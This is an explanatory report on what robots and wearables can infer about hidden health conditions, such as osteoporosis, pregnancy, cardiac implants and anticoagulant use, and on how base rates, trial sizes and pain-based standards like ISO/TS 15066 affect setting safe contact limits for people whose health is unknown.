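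The most useful item in the records was the number of primary care visits in the previous 12 months, which supplied 44% of the model's predictive information for these women and 72% for men of the same ages. The model may therefore be partly identifying people who see doctors often and so have more chances of a diagnosis.

The people in the comparison group had no diagnosis, but some of them probably had osteoporosis too, since it often goes undiagnosed. If the 55-year-old woman feels well and rarely sees a doctor, her records would probably resemble the comparison group's. A robot would also need access to her records, and privacy law may restrict what it can infer from them.

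### What a watch can reveal

A watch touches the skin and can collect data for weeks. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on Apple Watch and iPhone data from 162,000 people. The model condenses a week of hourly readings, such as heart rate, step count and walking speed, into a short list of numbers. The researchers combined these numbers with the output of another model, which analyses the pulse wave that the watch measures by shining light into the wrist. They tested how well the combination identified dozens of health conditions.

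The model detected pregnancy with an AUC of 0.92. The researchers labeled every week from nine months before delivery to one month after it as pregnant, and didn't report results for the early weeks separately. Late pregnancy changes a woman's pulse, walk and activity, so the model could do well overall and still miss a pregnancy at five weeks. The AUC was 0.93 among white women and 0.71 among Black women, although the second figure is based on only about 50 weeks of pregnancy data.

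A worn temperature sensor might do better in the early weeks of pregnancy. Early pregnancy raises body temperature by only a few tenths of a degree, and the ring that participants wore in *Biometrics of complete human pregnancy recorded by wearable devices* measures finger temperature in steps of 0.07°C. An ordinary thermal camera can be wrong by about two degrees, so a robot across the room can't replace the ring.

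Erturk and colleagues detected pacemakers with an AUC of 0.90. *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.91 using only the watch's motion sensor. When the wearer sits still, this sensor picks up the tiny movement of the body with each heartbeat, and a paced heart may have a recognisable rhythm. But people with pacemakers also tend to be older and to have heart disease, and the models may be recognising those traits instead. Neither study tested for defibrillators. Many defibrillators don't alter the heartbeat most of the time, so the man's implant might not affect his pulse.

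The motion sensor identified people on anticoagulants with an AUC of 0.82. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), an earlier study of Apple Watch users, reported 0.81 using the pulse wave and 0.78 using simpler baseline features. Some of that small improvement may come from detecting atrial fibrillation, the usual reason for taking these drugs. A watch that detected the irregular heartbeat would still flag patients as taking the drug after they had stopped.

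For osteoporosis and hearing loss, the combined model was no better than a baseline that used age, sex, body mass index and simple summaries of the watch data. Both models had an AUC of 0.87 for osteoporosis and 0.73 for hearing loss.

Age can account for much of a high AUC, because a model that only recognises older people will find many of those who are ill. For calcium-channel blockers, which lower blood pressure, Erturk and colleagues' model of the hourly readings had an AUC of 0.77 among men and 0.80 among women, but only 0.68 to 0.75 within separate age groups. A robot that needs to tell one 55-year-old from another would have an AUC closer to the lower figures.

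### Age and gait, which a camera can measure

Software can estimate age from an ordinary camera image. In a 2014 test by NIST, the US standards institute, the best program had an average error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. By February 2026, one program had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Older people's ages may still be harder to estimate. In 2014, NIST found that most programs made their largest errors on people aged 56 to 99, the group in which bone strength and anticoagulant use change most.

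Age wouldn't be a good proxy for osteoporosis even if the robot knew it exactly. If the robot knew that the woman weighed 67 kilograms but estimated her age as 58 instead of 55, her score on the age-and-weight rule would be 0.2 × (67 − 58), or 1.8, which rounds down to 1. The rule would then flag her, though it misses her at her true age, so the robot would protect her only because it had misjudged her age.

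Gait provides more information about a person's present physical condition. In *Video-based gait analysis using pose estimation can quantify gait differences*, Burch, Hamkins and colleagues (2026) filmed 68 older adults, of whom 25 were not frail, 25 were at an intermediate stage and 18 were frail. Their software located each person's joints in the video and calculated the time between steps. Its results explained 93% of the variation in manual measurements at a normal walking pace, but only 80% at a fast pace.

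The researchers found differences in gait between the three groups, but the software may still sort individuals incorrectly, because groups can differ on average even when many people in different groups walk alike. Someone may also walk slowly because of a sore knee, or briskly despite having brittle bones.

The wider evidence on gait comes mostly from small studies in controlled settings. *Use of Computer Vision with Conventional Video Recordings of Gait* (Banarjee, Bilic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 studies of older adults. Half of the studies had 37 participants or fewer, and only four took place in homes or residential care. Fifteen aimed to screen people for a condition, only two of them for fall risk. The review concludes that the technique is feasible but the evidence doesn't yet support routine clinical use.

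Worn sensors avoid some of a camera's problems. Griškevičius, Daunoravičienė and colleagues classified frailty using six motion sensors on people's legs (*Retrospective Frailty Assessment in Older Adults Using Inertial Measurement Unit-Based Deep Learning*, 2025). A care home could ask residents to wear such sensors, but a delivery robot can't rely on passers-by wearing them.

### Why accuracy falls outside a study

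Studies often compare people who are clearly ill with people who are clearly healthy. Kaur and colleagues, for example, used X-rays in two classes, normal and osteoporosis, with no class for the low bone mass in between, which is common in women over 50.

Suppose a test estimates T-scores with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.7. A woman with a true score of −0.5 has about a 0.2% chance of a result at or below the osteoporosis threshold of −2.5. For a woman with a true score of −2.3, the chance is about 39%. Neither woman has osteoporosis, but a study that includes only women like the first will find a much higher specificity than the test has among women in general.

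Low prevalence also makes each flag less reliable, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Machine Learning Approach for Frailty Detection in Long-Term Care* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that frailty affects over 50% of older adults in long-term care. *Comparative evaluation of deep learning models for three-class frailty assessment* puts the share among older people living at home at about 13 to 23%. If a camera had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, then 80% of its flags would be correct in a care home where half the residents were frail, but only 37% would be correct in homes where 13% of older people were frail.

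The fall is steeper for rarer conditions. Of the people Erturk and colleagues tested their models on, 0.56% had a pacemaker. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 82% each, if the scores of people with and without pacemakers follow bell curves of equal width. Among 10,000 watch wearers, the model would flag 46 of the 56 people with pacemakers, along with about 1,790 people without one. A program that always answered "no pacemaker" would be 99.4% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor measure for rare conditions.

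Clothing and surroundings also make it harder to assess a person's walk on camera. In a laboratory, people usually walk along a clear path in full view of the camera. At home, a dressing gown can hide the hips and knees, so the software has to estimate where the joints are. A table may block the view of the feet. Carrying a heavy bag, wearing loose slippers or stepping around a dog can make a healthy person's walk look unsteady.

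A robot may also see someone only briefly. *Validation of a Deep Learning-Based Markerless Video System for Gait Speed Assessment* uses a 10-metre walk, a standard distance in clinics. Someone who crosses a three-metre kitchen at 1.2 metres per second is in view for 2.5 seconds, or four to five steps, and may be speeding up or slowing down for most of them. The watch model, by contrast, uses a week of readings, with at least five days of wear.

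The farther away a face is, the less detail a camera captures. NIST now reports errors in age estimation by the number of pixels between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. An adult's pupils are about 6.3 centimetres apart. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree view, that is about 60 pixels at one metre and 12 at five metres. A robot may not get a good view of a person's face until it is close enough to bump into them.

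### What a machine could detect from a distance

The table applies the four questions to all six conditions, using hearing loss as the example of a hidden disability. It gives an AUC where the studies didn't report sensitivity and specificity.

| Condition | Physical signal | Sensor | Does a machine in a room or street have it? | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | Thinner, less dense bone | X-ray scanner, or ultrasound on a finger | No | Ultrasound with age and weight: AUC 0.73–0.80. Medical records, women aged 40–65: sensitivity 82%, specificity 87% |
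| Early pregnancy | Hormones in blood and urine, slight rise in temperature | Urine test, worn temperature sensor | No | Watch, all stages together: AUC 0.92. Early weeks alone: unknown |
| Cardiac implant | Metal case, radio signals from some models, sometimes a paced heartbeat | Metal detector, radio receiver, worn pulse sensor | Rarely, apart from security gates | Watch, pacemakers only: AUC 0.90–0.91 |
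| Anticoagulant use | Slower clotting | Blood test | No | Watch: AUC 0.81–0.82, probably through age and heart rhythm |
| Epilepsy | Abnormal brain activity, visible movement in some seizures | Electrodes on the scalp, or a camera during a seizure | Camera only | Between seizures, from a distance: unknown |
| Hearing loss | Weaker response to sound | Hearing test, or a loudspeaker and camera | Often, for a rough check | Watch: AUC 0.72–0.73 |

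None of these figures comes from a machine observing strangers in a room or on a street, so the fourth question has no good answer for any of the six.

Better equipment could make some conditions detectable, but not others. A camera, microphone or thermal sensor can measure only the light, sound and heat that reach it from a person. Anticoagulants leave no distinctive trace in any of these unless the person bleeds or bruises. Osteoporosis generally leaves none until a bone breaks. A machine could measure bone density with X-rays, but routinely X-raying passers-by would be unacceptable. Ultrasound would avoid the radiation, but it needs contact with the skin.

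Five weeks into a pregnancy, a visitor has pregnancy hormones in her blood and urine, but the changes in her temperature and pulse are smaller than the ordinary differences between healthy women. Between seizures, the electrical brain signals of a person with epilepsy measure only millionths of a volt at the scalp, too weak for a receiver across the room to separate from the building's electrical noise.

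Therefore, no sensor that would be safe to use on everyone could detect these four conditions from a distance, even in principle. More powerful software could better estimate how likely each condition is from someone's age, build and walk, but it would give the same estimate for two women who looked and moved alike, even if only one had osteoporosis.

Cardiac implants are hidden from machines mainly because of the sensors that machines carry today. A metal detector in a doorway can respond to an implant, but it may not be able to tell the implant from keys in a breast pocket, and its magnetic field could interfere with the implant if the man lingered there. Many newer implants send data by radio to a monitor or phone. Manufacturers could in principle add a signal that nearby robots would recognise, but that would disclose the implant, so the patient would need a say in it.

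Hearing loss and seizures can show in a person's behavior. A robot can give a spoken warning and check whether a man looks up or moves. If he doesn't, he may be deaf, wearing headphones, or thinking about something else. The robot doesn't need to identify the reason, because it should stop in each case. Likewise, if a woman suddenly stiffens or stops responding while the robot is handing her a hot drink, it can keep hold of the cup without determining whether she has epilepsy.

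## Calculating whom a graded scheme misses

A camera can't detect osteoporosis from across a room, but it can estimate age, and osteoporosis becomes more common with age. Suppose the home robot therefore applies a strict limit to everyone who looks 65 or over and a looser one to everyone who looks younger. Before building the robot, its designers can work out from published prevalence figures how many people with osteoporosis would get the looser limit.

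### One thousand people over 50

Suppose there are 1,000 people aged 50 or over, 550 of them aged 50 to 64 and 450 aged 65 or over. In CDC's national figures for men and women combined, 8.4% of the younger group and 17.7% of the older group have osteoporosis. Assume also that the robot judges everyone's age perfectly, which is the best case for the rule.

| | Has osteoporosis | Does not have it | Total |
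|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over: strict limit | 80 | 370 | 450 |
| 50–64: looser limit | 46 | 504 | 550 |
| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

The rule finds 80 of the 126 people with osteoporosis, a sensitivity of 63%. It misses 46, including the 55-year-old woman in the kitchen, and it restricts 370 people who don't have the disease. The prevalence figures come from a sample, and CDC gives standard errors of 1.2 percentage points for the younger group and 1.8 for the older. Allowing for sampling error, the rule could miss about 33 to 59 people, and its sensitivity could be about 55% to 71%.

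About 37 of the 46 are women, because osteoporosis is four times as common among women as among men at these ages. If the rule also protected every woman aged 50 to 64, it would cover about 117 of the 126, or 93%, but it would restrict nearly three-quarters of the 1,000.

The robot could also ask people whether they have osteoporosis. If 30% of the 46 know their diagnosis and mention it, 32 are still missed. But 30% is about the share of all people over 50 with osteoporosis in the US who know they have it, and the people this rule misses are all under 65. Among people in their fifties, the share found was 15%, which would leave 39. *Clinical Disorders in a Post War British Cohort Reaching Retirement* found that 79% of those with osteoporosis had no diagnosis or treatment, which would leave 36. Some people who know may also prefer not to tell a robot.

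Asking people whether they have a condition also produces false alarms. In the Canadian study *An update of the prevalence of osteoporosis*, 12.7% of women said they had osteoporosis, but scans confirmed it in only 5.9%. Some of the unconfirmed cases may be women whose bones improved with treatment after their diagnosis.

Most people who break a bone don't have osteoporosis, so even a perfect test for osteoporosis would miss them. In *Deterioration of Cortical and Trabecular Microstructure Identifies Women With Osteopenia*, Chapurlat, Bui and colleagues (2019) followed 2,100 French women past menopause, with an average age of 67. Over four years, 23% of the women with osteoporosis broke a bone, compared with 8% of the others. But only 114 women had osteoporosis, and they accounted for 26 of the 183 women with fractures (14%). The 613 women aged 70 and over accounted for 73 (40%). A crude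 age rule would have included more of the women who broke a bone than a perfect test for osteoporosis, because it covers five times as many women.

Many of those women were in the study because they had mild bone loss, which might exaggerate the contrast. But a more general sample of 561 women within the study gave a similar result. Of the 106 who broke a bone over eight years, 14 had osteoporosis.

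### When grading helps the people it is meant to protect

The strict limit lowers the risk for the 80 people the rule finds, and the looser limit raises it for the 46 it misses. Whether people with osteoporosis benefit as a group depends on which effect is larger.

Let s be the rule's sensitivity. Let an affected person's risk of injury be L under the strict limit, U under one uniform limit for everybody, and H under the looser limit for people the robot judges robust. Under grading, the average risk for affected people is:

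sL + (1 − s)H

Grading helps them only if this is less than U. Since U is the same as sU + (1 − s)U, the condition becomes:

s(U − L) > (1 − s)(H − U)

The left side is the harm that the strict limit prevents among people the rule finds, and the right side is the harm that the looser limit adds among people it misses. Solving for s gives the lowest sensitivity at which the scheme breaks even:

s = (H − U) ÷ (H − L)

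Suppose the risks L, U and H are 1, 2 and 4 injuries per 10,000 contacts. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The break-even sensitivity is then (4 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1), or two-thirds. The age rule's sensitivity is 63%, just below that.

If each of the 126 people has 1,000 contacts with a robot in a year, the uniform limit leads to about 25 injuries. The graded scheme leads to about 26, with 8 among the 80 people it finds and 18 among the 46 it misses. The total barely changes, but the 46 people it misses suffer twice as many injuries as they would under the uniform limit.

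The break-even point depends heavily on how far the scheme loosens the limit. The table keeps L at 1 and U at 2:

| Risk under the looser limit (H) | Sensitivity needed to break even | Average risk under the age rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per 10,000 | 50% | 1.7 per 10,000 |
| 4 per 10,000 | 67% | 2.1 per 10,000 |
| 8 per 10,000 | 86% | 3.6 per 10,000 |

The age rule's narrow failure at H = 4 shouldn't carry much weight, because its sensitivity is within sampling error of two-thirds. The formula also assumes that affected people of all ages face the same risks. Those over 65 probably have weaker bones and fall more often, so a strict limit may prevent more injuries among them. If their risks were more than about 15% higher than the younger group's under every limit, the age rule would reduce total injuries, though it would still double the risk for the 55-year-old woman.

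Medicine has tested a scheme that loosens protection for people at low risk. The WISDOM trial compared yearly mammograms with breast cancer screening based on each woman's risk. In *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, Fernandez (2025) reports that the 26% of women at lowest risk put off screening until they reached 50 or their predicted risk matched that of a 50-year-old. The 62% at average risk had a mammogram every two years, 8% had one every year, and the 2% at highest risk had two screenings a year. So 88% of the women were offered less screening than under the uniform yearly rule.

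epocrates' *SABCS 2025* (2025) gives the results for the 28,372 women whom the researchers assigned at random. Cancers at stage IIB or later occurred at a rate of 30 per 100,000 person-years with graded screening and 48 with yearly mammograms. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 40 fewer to 4 more, which is good evidence that grading was not much worse, but doesn't establish that it was better.

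The trial sorted women by their genes, breast density and medical history, which predict breast cancer far better than a person's face or walk predicts weak bones. The researchers also decided in advance what would count against grading. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* lists two main tests, that graded screening should do no worse on late-stage cancers and that it should lead to fewer biopsies. Graded screening passed the first, but the number of biopsies didn't fall. A robot maker who wants to loosen limits for people who look robust could run a similar trial comparing graded limits with a uniform one, with injuries among people with osteoporosis as the main outcome.

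### If perception can only make the limit stricter

Under a protective-only adjustment, people who look robust get the uniform limit instead of a looser one. H then equals U, so the right side of the condition is zero, and the scheme helps affected people as a group at any sensitivity above zero.

With the same invented risks, injuries among the 126 fall from about 25 a year to 17. All eight prevented injuries are among the 80 people the rule finds. The other 46 face the same risk as if the robot had no camera.

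This works only if the makers choose the uniform limit without relying on the camera. If they relax the limit for everyone else from a risk of 2 to a risk of 4 because they expect the camera to pick out frail people, they have in effect brought back the looser limit.

Britain used a protective-only scheme during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lockdown rules applied to everyone, and the health service advised people on a list of the most vulnerable to "shield" by staying at home and avoiding contact. Jani, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations*, studied 1.3 million people in the west of Scotland, of whom 2% were on the list:

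| Group | Share of population | Deaths from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to shield | 2% | 140 (14%) |
| Moderate risk, general advice only | 27% | 803 (78%) |
| Low risk | 71% | 84 (8%) |

The list did identify people in danger, who died at a far higher rate than the low-risk group. But most deaths were among people the health service had classed as moderate risk, many of them over 70. Jani and colleagues estimate that preventing at least 80% of the deaths would have required 28.8% of the population to shield. The 14% slightly understates how well the list worked, because shielding presumably prevented some deaths among the people on it.

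In *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) estimated that benefit for England by modelling what would have happened if people on the list had met as many others as everyone else their age did. They estimated that shielding reduced COVID-19 deaths among people on the list by 23%. Direct comparisons are harder to interpret because the people who shielded were sicker to begin with. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rates one such study inconclusive for that reason.

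In the model, shielding also prevented deaths among people who weren't on the list, because those who stayed at home infected fewer others. A robot's gentleness has no such indirect benefit, so moving slowly around an 80-year-old does not protect the 55-year-old in the next room.

### The chance that a group includes someone affected

So far the robot has dealt with one person at a time. In a day centre or at a family lunch, it moves among several, and the chance that at least one of them has osteoporosis rises quickly with the size of the group. *The Wells–Riley Model Revisited II*, which deals with infections indoors, gives a formula for the chance that a room of N people contains nobody infectious. It works equally well for osteoporosis:

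chance that nobody is affected = (1 − prevalence)^N

At a prevalence of 12.6%, the chance that nobody in a group of ten is affected is 0.874^10, or 26%, so the chance that at least one person is affected is 74%. That chance is 24% for a couple and 95% for a group of 23.

The formula assumes that one person's health is independent of another's. Real groups are often similar in age, which changes the answer. The chance is 86% among ten people aged 65 or over and 58% among ten people aged 50 to 64. The age rule would apply the looser limit to all ten people in the younger group, so it would be wrong about at least one of them more often than not.

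This matters most when the robot chooses one speed for a whole room. It may be fairly confident that the nearest person is healthy, but it can't be nearly as confident that everyone it might bump into on the way to the door is healthy.

### Why prevalences cannot simply be added

A designer who adds up the prevalences of several hidden conditions counts anyone with two of them twice. CDC's *Disability Impacts All of Us Infographic* lists six types of disability among US adults, including problems with thinking and memory (13.9%), mobility (12.2%) and hearing (6.2%). The six percentages add up to 49.1%, but only a little over a quarter of adults have any disability.

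Treating the six types as independent would give a better estimate. Multiplying the shares of people without each type gives 60%, which would mean 40% have at least one. The true figure is lower because disabilities tend to occur together. For example, someone who has trouble walking is more likely than average to have trouble living independently.

Hidden conditions overlap in the same way. Downes, Guthrie and colleagues (2025), in *Health conditions in adults with atrial fibrillation compared with the general population*, examined English medical records for 34,338 adults with this irregular heartbeat, the usual reason for taking anticoagulants, and 907,739 without it:

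| Recorded condition | With atrial fibrillation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture of the hip, wrist or spine | 15% | 5% |
| Hearing loss | 24% | 9% |
| Dementia | 11% | 1.4% |

Much of the difference is due to age, since 83% of the people with atrial fibrillation were 65 or over. But whatever the cause, an old man on apixaban who meets the robot is more likely than most people to also have fragile bones and poor hearing. According to *Trends in Multiple Chronic Conditions Among US Adults, By Life Stage*, 78.8% of Americans aged 65 and over had at least two chronic conditions in 2023.

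Because the conditions overlap, adding their prevalences overstates how many people are affected, but many of those people face several risks at once. From separate prevalences alone, a designer can tell only that the share of people with at least one condition lies between the largest prevalence and the sum. Narrowing that range requires a survey that records all the conditions for each person.

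### How little a clean record can show

Suppose the makers run a trial in which the robot touches people over 50 a total of 10,000 times, and nobody breaks a bone. That sounds reassuring. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much risk such a record leaves open, which Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain for surgeons. If each contact carries a risk p, the chance of n contacts without an injury is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, and for large n the answer is very close to:

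highest plausible risk = 3 ÷ n

Eypasch and colleagues applied this "rule of three" to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

For the robot, 10,000 contacts without a fracture mean the average risk is probably no higher than 3 in 10,000. But only 12.6% of those contacts (1,260) were with people who have osteoporosis. For them the limit is 3 ÷ 1,260, or about 1 in 420, eight times as high. For the people the age rule misses, who account for about 460 contacts, the limit is about 1 in 150. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn of the same problem with medicines, where an average can hide a much larger risk in one group of patients.

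A trial of this size would also be too small to distinguish a good scheme from a bad one. With the invented risks, the chance of seeing no injuries among people with osteoporosis in 10,000 contacts is 78% under the uniform limit and 77% under the graded scheme. To show that the risk to people with osteoporosis was below 2 in 10,000, the makers would need 15,000 contacts with them and no injuries, which would take about 119,000 contacts in all.

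Even these limits may be too low, because they depend on assumptions that a real trial could easily break:

- **Who takes part.** Healthy people may be more likely to volunteer. If only 2% of the contacts were with people who have osteoporosis, the limit for them would be 1 in 67.
- **How many people take part.** The rule of three assumes independent observations, and 1,000 contacts with one person are not independent. If ten people supplied all 10,000 contacts, there is a 26% chance that none of them had osteoporosis.
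- **Whether anyone would notice an injury.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. Spinal fractures often go unnoticed. If only one fracture in ten reached the makers, the limit for people with osteoporosis would be 1 in 42.

The last problem is worse once the robot is on sale, because makers then depend on customers to contact them. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

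The rule of three's figure of 1 in 420 is a worst case, not an estimate of the real risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for combining the record with existing knowledge. In its example, 167 patients receive a new X-ray dye without a serious reaction, so the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors expect the new dye to be roughly similar, the highest plausible risk falls to 0.11%. A robot maker could likewise start from laboratory tests of how much force old bones can bear, as long as those tests also cover the way people fall.

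Winkler and colleagues also show that a deliberately pessimistic figure can mislead when used in a further calculation. If a cautious designer using the break-even formula overestimated the risk under the uniform limit as 3 instead of 2, and left the other two risks at 1 and 4, the break-even sensitivity would fall from 67% to 33%. The age rule would then appear to pass easily, and the overestimate would have strengthened the case for loosening the uniform limit.

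### What an audit should record

An injury log that lists each injured person's known conditions would miss undiagnosed ones. Most people with osteoporotic fractures in the German records that Hadji and colleagues studied had no osteoporosis diagnosis, so such a log would wrongly count them as having healthy bones. It would also leave out the people the robot touched without injuring, and their number is needed to calculate the risk of injury.

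An audit that could answer these questions would record:

- how many contacts each person had with the robot, and how many people there were
- the class the robot gave the person each time, the limit it applied, and the force and speed it measured
- every knock, stumble and fall, including those that hurt nobody
- what people say about pain and injuries when someone asks them a few weeks later
- bone density, from scans of a random sample of users that includes people the robot judged robust

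Stumbles and falls are far more common than fractures, so counting them reveals a difference between two schemes sooner. If one limit causes twice as many stumbles as another, the makers can change it without waiting for someone to break a hip.

Only the scans on the list show whom the scheme misses. Scanning only the people the robot flags would show how many of them have osteoporosis, but not how many people with osteoporosis it fails to flag. To measure a sensitivity of about 63% to within plus or minus ten percentage points, the makers would need about 90 people with the disease, so they would have to scan roughly 700 people over 50. That is a substantial study, but it is far easier than collecting 119,000 contacts, and the makers could do it before the robot touches anyone.

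## Setting the limit for a person whose health is unknown

Makers who know how many people their rule misses still have to choose a default limit for those people. Most would start from the contact limits in the international standard for industrial robots, which come partly from experiments in which researchers pressed on healthy volunteers until it began to hurt.

### Where the contact limits come from

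In *Kollaborierende Roboter*, Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) measured when pressure turns into pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 people in Mainz, Germany. They held each person still and pressed a square plunger, 14 millimetres across with rounded edges, against places from the forehead to the calf. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the volunteer pushed a button, according to *Pain threshold map*, a description by DGUV, the German accident insurers who commissioned the study.

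The force at which people felt pain varied widely. On the chewing muscle in the cheek, half the volunteers felt pain by 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. One in ten felt it by 9 newtons, and another one in ten didn't feel it until 26 or more.

In 2016, ISO used the Mainz results for pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, its specification for robots that work beside people. It took the force limits from older literature and treated them as provisional. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) set out to replace the provisional limits. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using a plunger for slow squeezing and a swinging pendulum for knocks. They strapped each body part in place and gave people sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles in advance. The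 pendulum struck slightly faster each time until the person said "stop".

In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) used a similar pendulum on the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men, but left the struck arm or leg free to move.

All three teams screened out people who might come to harm:

| Study | Who took part | Whom the researchers left out |
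|---|---|---|
| Muttray and colleagues | 100 people aged 18 to 66, half of them under 32 | People with known osteoporosis, heart disease, clotting disorders or nervous-system disease; pregnant women; people taking anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs |
| Behrens and colleagues | 112 people of working age | Anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results |
| Han and colleagues | 37 men aged 19 to 32 | People taking medicines; people with diabetes, high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat, or diseases of the nerves, muscles or bones |

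The Mainz rules would have excluded the neighbour on apixaban and the man with the defibrillator. They would also have excluded the 29-year-old visitor if she had known she was pregnant. The woman with osteoporosis might have been admitted, because the doctors relied on questions and a physical examination, and she has no symptoms or diagnosis.

Screening continued after the tests began. One woman developed bruises on her thigh and calf after the second round of measurements, so the researchers withdrew her on medical grounds and found a replacement. Others declined to take part because they were afraid of pain. It was right to protect these people, but each decision left the sample a little tougher than the public.

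DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary of the Mainz study, calls the measured thresholds safe for healthy people but says the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

### Which percentile, and of whom?

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that the safety limit in ISO/TS 15066 is meant to be the third quartile of volunteers' pain thresholds, the value that three-quarters of the thresholds fall below. At that limit, three out of four healthy people already feel some pain.

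The table gives the force, in newtons, at which a brief knock from a blunt object began to hurt in their tests:

| Body part | Most sensitive person | Median | Third quartile | Least sensitive person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 10 | 85 | 133 | 486 |
| Breastbone | 15 | 68 | 111 | 240 |
| Pelvic bone | 47 | 116 | 153 | 381 |
| Forearm bone | 59 | 140 | 193 | 481 |

A designer could choose a lower percentile. Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve to such data that gives the limit for any percentile, which can be written as:

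limit = median × (q ÷ (1 − q))^k

Here q is the share of people who feel pain at or below the limit, and k measures how much people differ. For the breastbone, k is about 0.45, based on the figures in the table. Setting q to 0.75 gives the same limit as before, about 111 newtons. To keep the share of people who feel pain to 5%, the designer would have to lower the limit to 68 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)^0.45, or 18 newtons, and the robot would have to move at about a sixth of the speed.

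The full model also adjusts for sex, because women feel pain at lower forces on some parts of the body. Behrens and colleagues base their proposed limits on the assumption that 70% of the people near the robot are men. That may suit a factory, but a care home would need lower limits.

Moving this slowly would spare people who feel pain easily, but they aren't necessarily the people who injure easily. The volunteer who felt pain most easily at the breastbone may have had excellent bones. A percentile describes only the population the sample represents, and these samples represent healthy adults of working age. The Mainz study includes no harmless contacts with people diagnosed with osteoporosis, so the rule of three can't set an upper limit on their risk at any percentile.

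### Why pain is a poor guide to fractures and bleeding

Pain thresholds hardly changed with age in the Mainz study. If anything they rose slightly, and Muttray and colleagues saw no need to take age into account when setting limits. That is reasonable for pain, which depends on nerves in the skin and the tissue beneath it. But a limit based on pain is the same for a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, even though the older person's hip will usually break under a much smaller load.

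Not knowing a person's health may not matter for a direct knock on the hip. The Fraunhofer tests suggest a limit of about 150 newtons at the pelvic bone, roughly a fifth of the 700 newtons that nearly all older women's thigh bones should withstand. The margin is harder to judge at the ribs. Han and colleagues avoided the hand and pelvis because protruding bones there are more likely to break, so their results don't cover the places where a fragile skeleton is most exposed.

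A force limit based on pain doesn't always prevent bruising. In the Mainz study, the plunger stopped when it began to hurt, but the researchers still recorded 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750. The bruises occurred in 10 of the 100 volunteers, all of whom had normal clotting, and only from the second round of pressing onwards. An anticoagulant doesn't make a squeeze hurt sooner, so the neighbour would feel pain at the same force as he would without the drug, but bleed for longer. A robot that repeatedly grips the same forearm to help him up could bruise him without exceeding a pain-based limit.

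None of the three experiments could have shown how a push leads to a fall, because the two larger studies fixed people in place, and Han and colleagues had people stand for the thigh tests but told them to hold on to a support so that they wouldn't fall.

A rough calculation suggests how serious this omission is. Suppose the 55-year-old woman stands still and the robot pushes steadily on her breastbone, 1.2 metres above the floor. Her weight is about 660 newtons, and her centre of mass is roughly 10 centimetres in front of her heels. If she neither leans into the push nor steps back, she starts to tip at:

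660 × 0.1 ÷ 1.2 = 55 newtons

Behrens and Pliske propose a limit of 90 newtons for steady pressure on the chest. A healthy person would take a step to keep their balance, but someone with slow reactions might not, so the robot could push them over without hurting their chest. For a steady push on someone standing, the designer should use the lower of the two figures, with a further margin for poor balance.

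Behrens and colleagues think the pain-based limits are already too strict. They expect the limits to make robots slow, and note that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. They call for a debate about basing some future limits on the onset of injury rather than pain. For healthy factory workers, some pain may be a fair trade for faster robots.

The gap between pain and injury is the only protection the limits give people with hidden conditions. Suppose someone's tissue is injured at half the load that injures a healthy person's. If the limit were set at the onset of pain, she would be injured at 1.5 times the limit, which leaves some margin. If the standard raised the limit to the point where healthy people start to bruise, the robot could lawfully apply twice the load that injures her.

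### What the standards require

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Zanella and colleagues point out that its second part includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. Under the new edition, a robot no longer counts as safe for people in itself, so a company must now show that the whole application is safe, including the tool, the task and the surroundings.

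The unchanged figures may be too high even for the people they were meant for. When Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz pressure tests on 11 people with the same kind of plunger, pain began at much lower pressures on most of the body. Their results imply a limit of 40 newtons per square centimetre for the abdomen, compared with 140 from the Mainz data. Behrens and Pliske strongly recommend the lower figures. Their sample was small, but the results of a South Korean study with the same set-up were closer to theirs than to those from Mainz.

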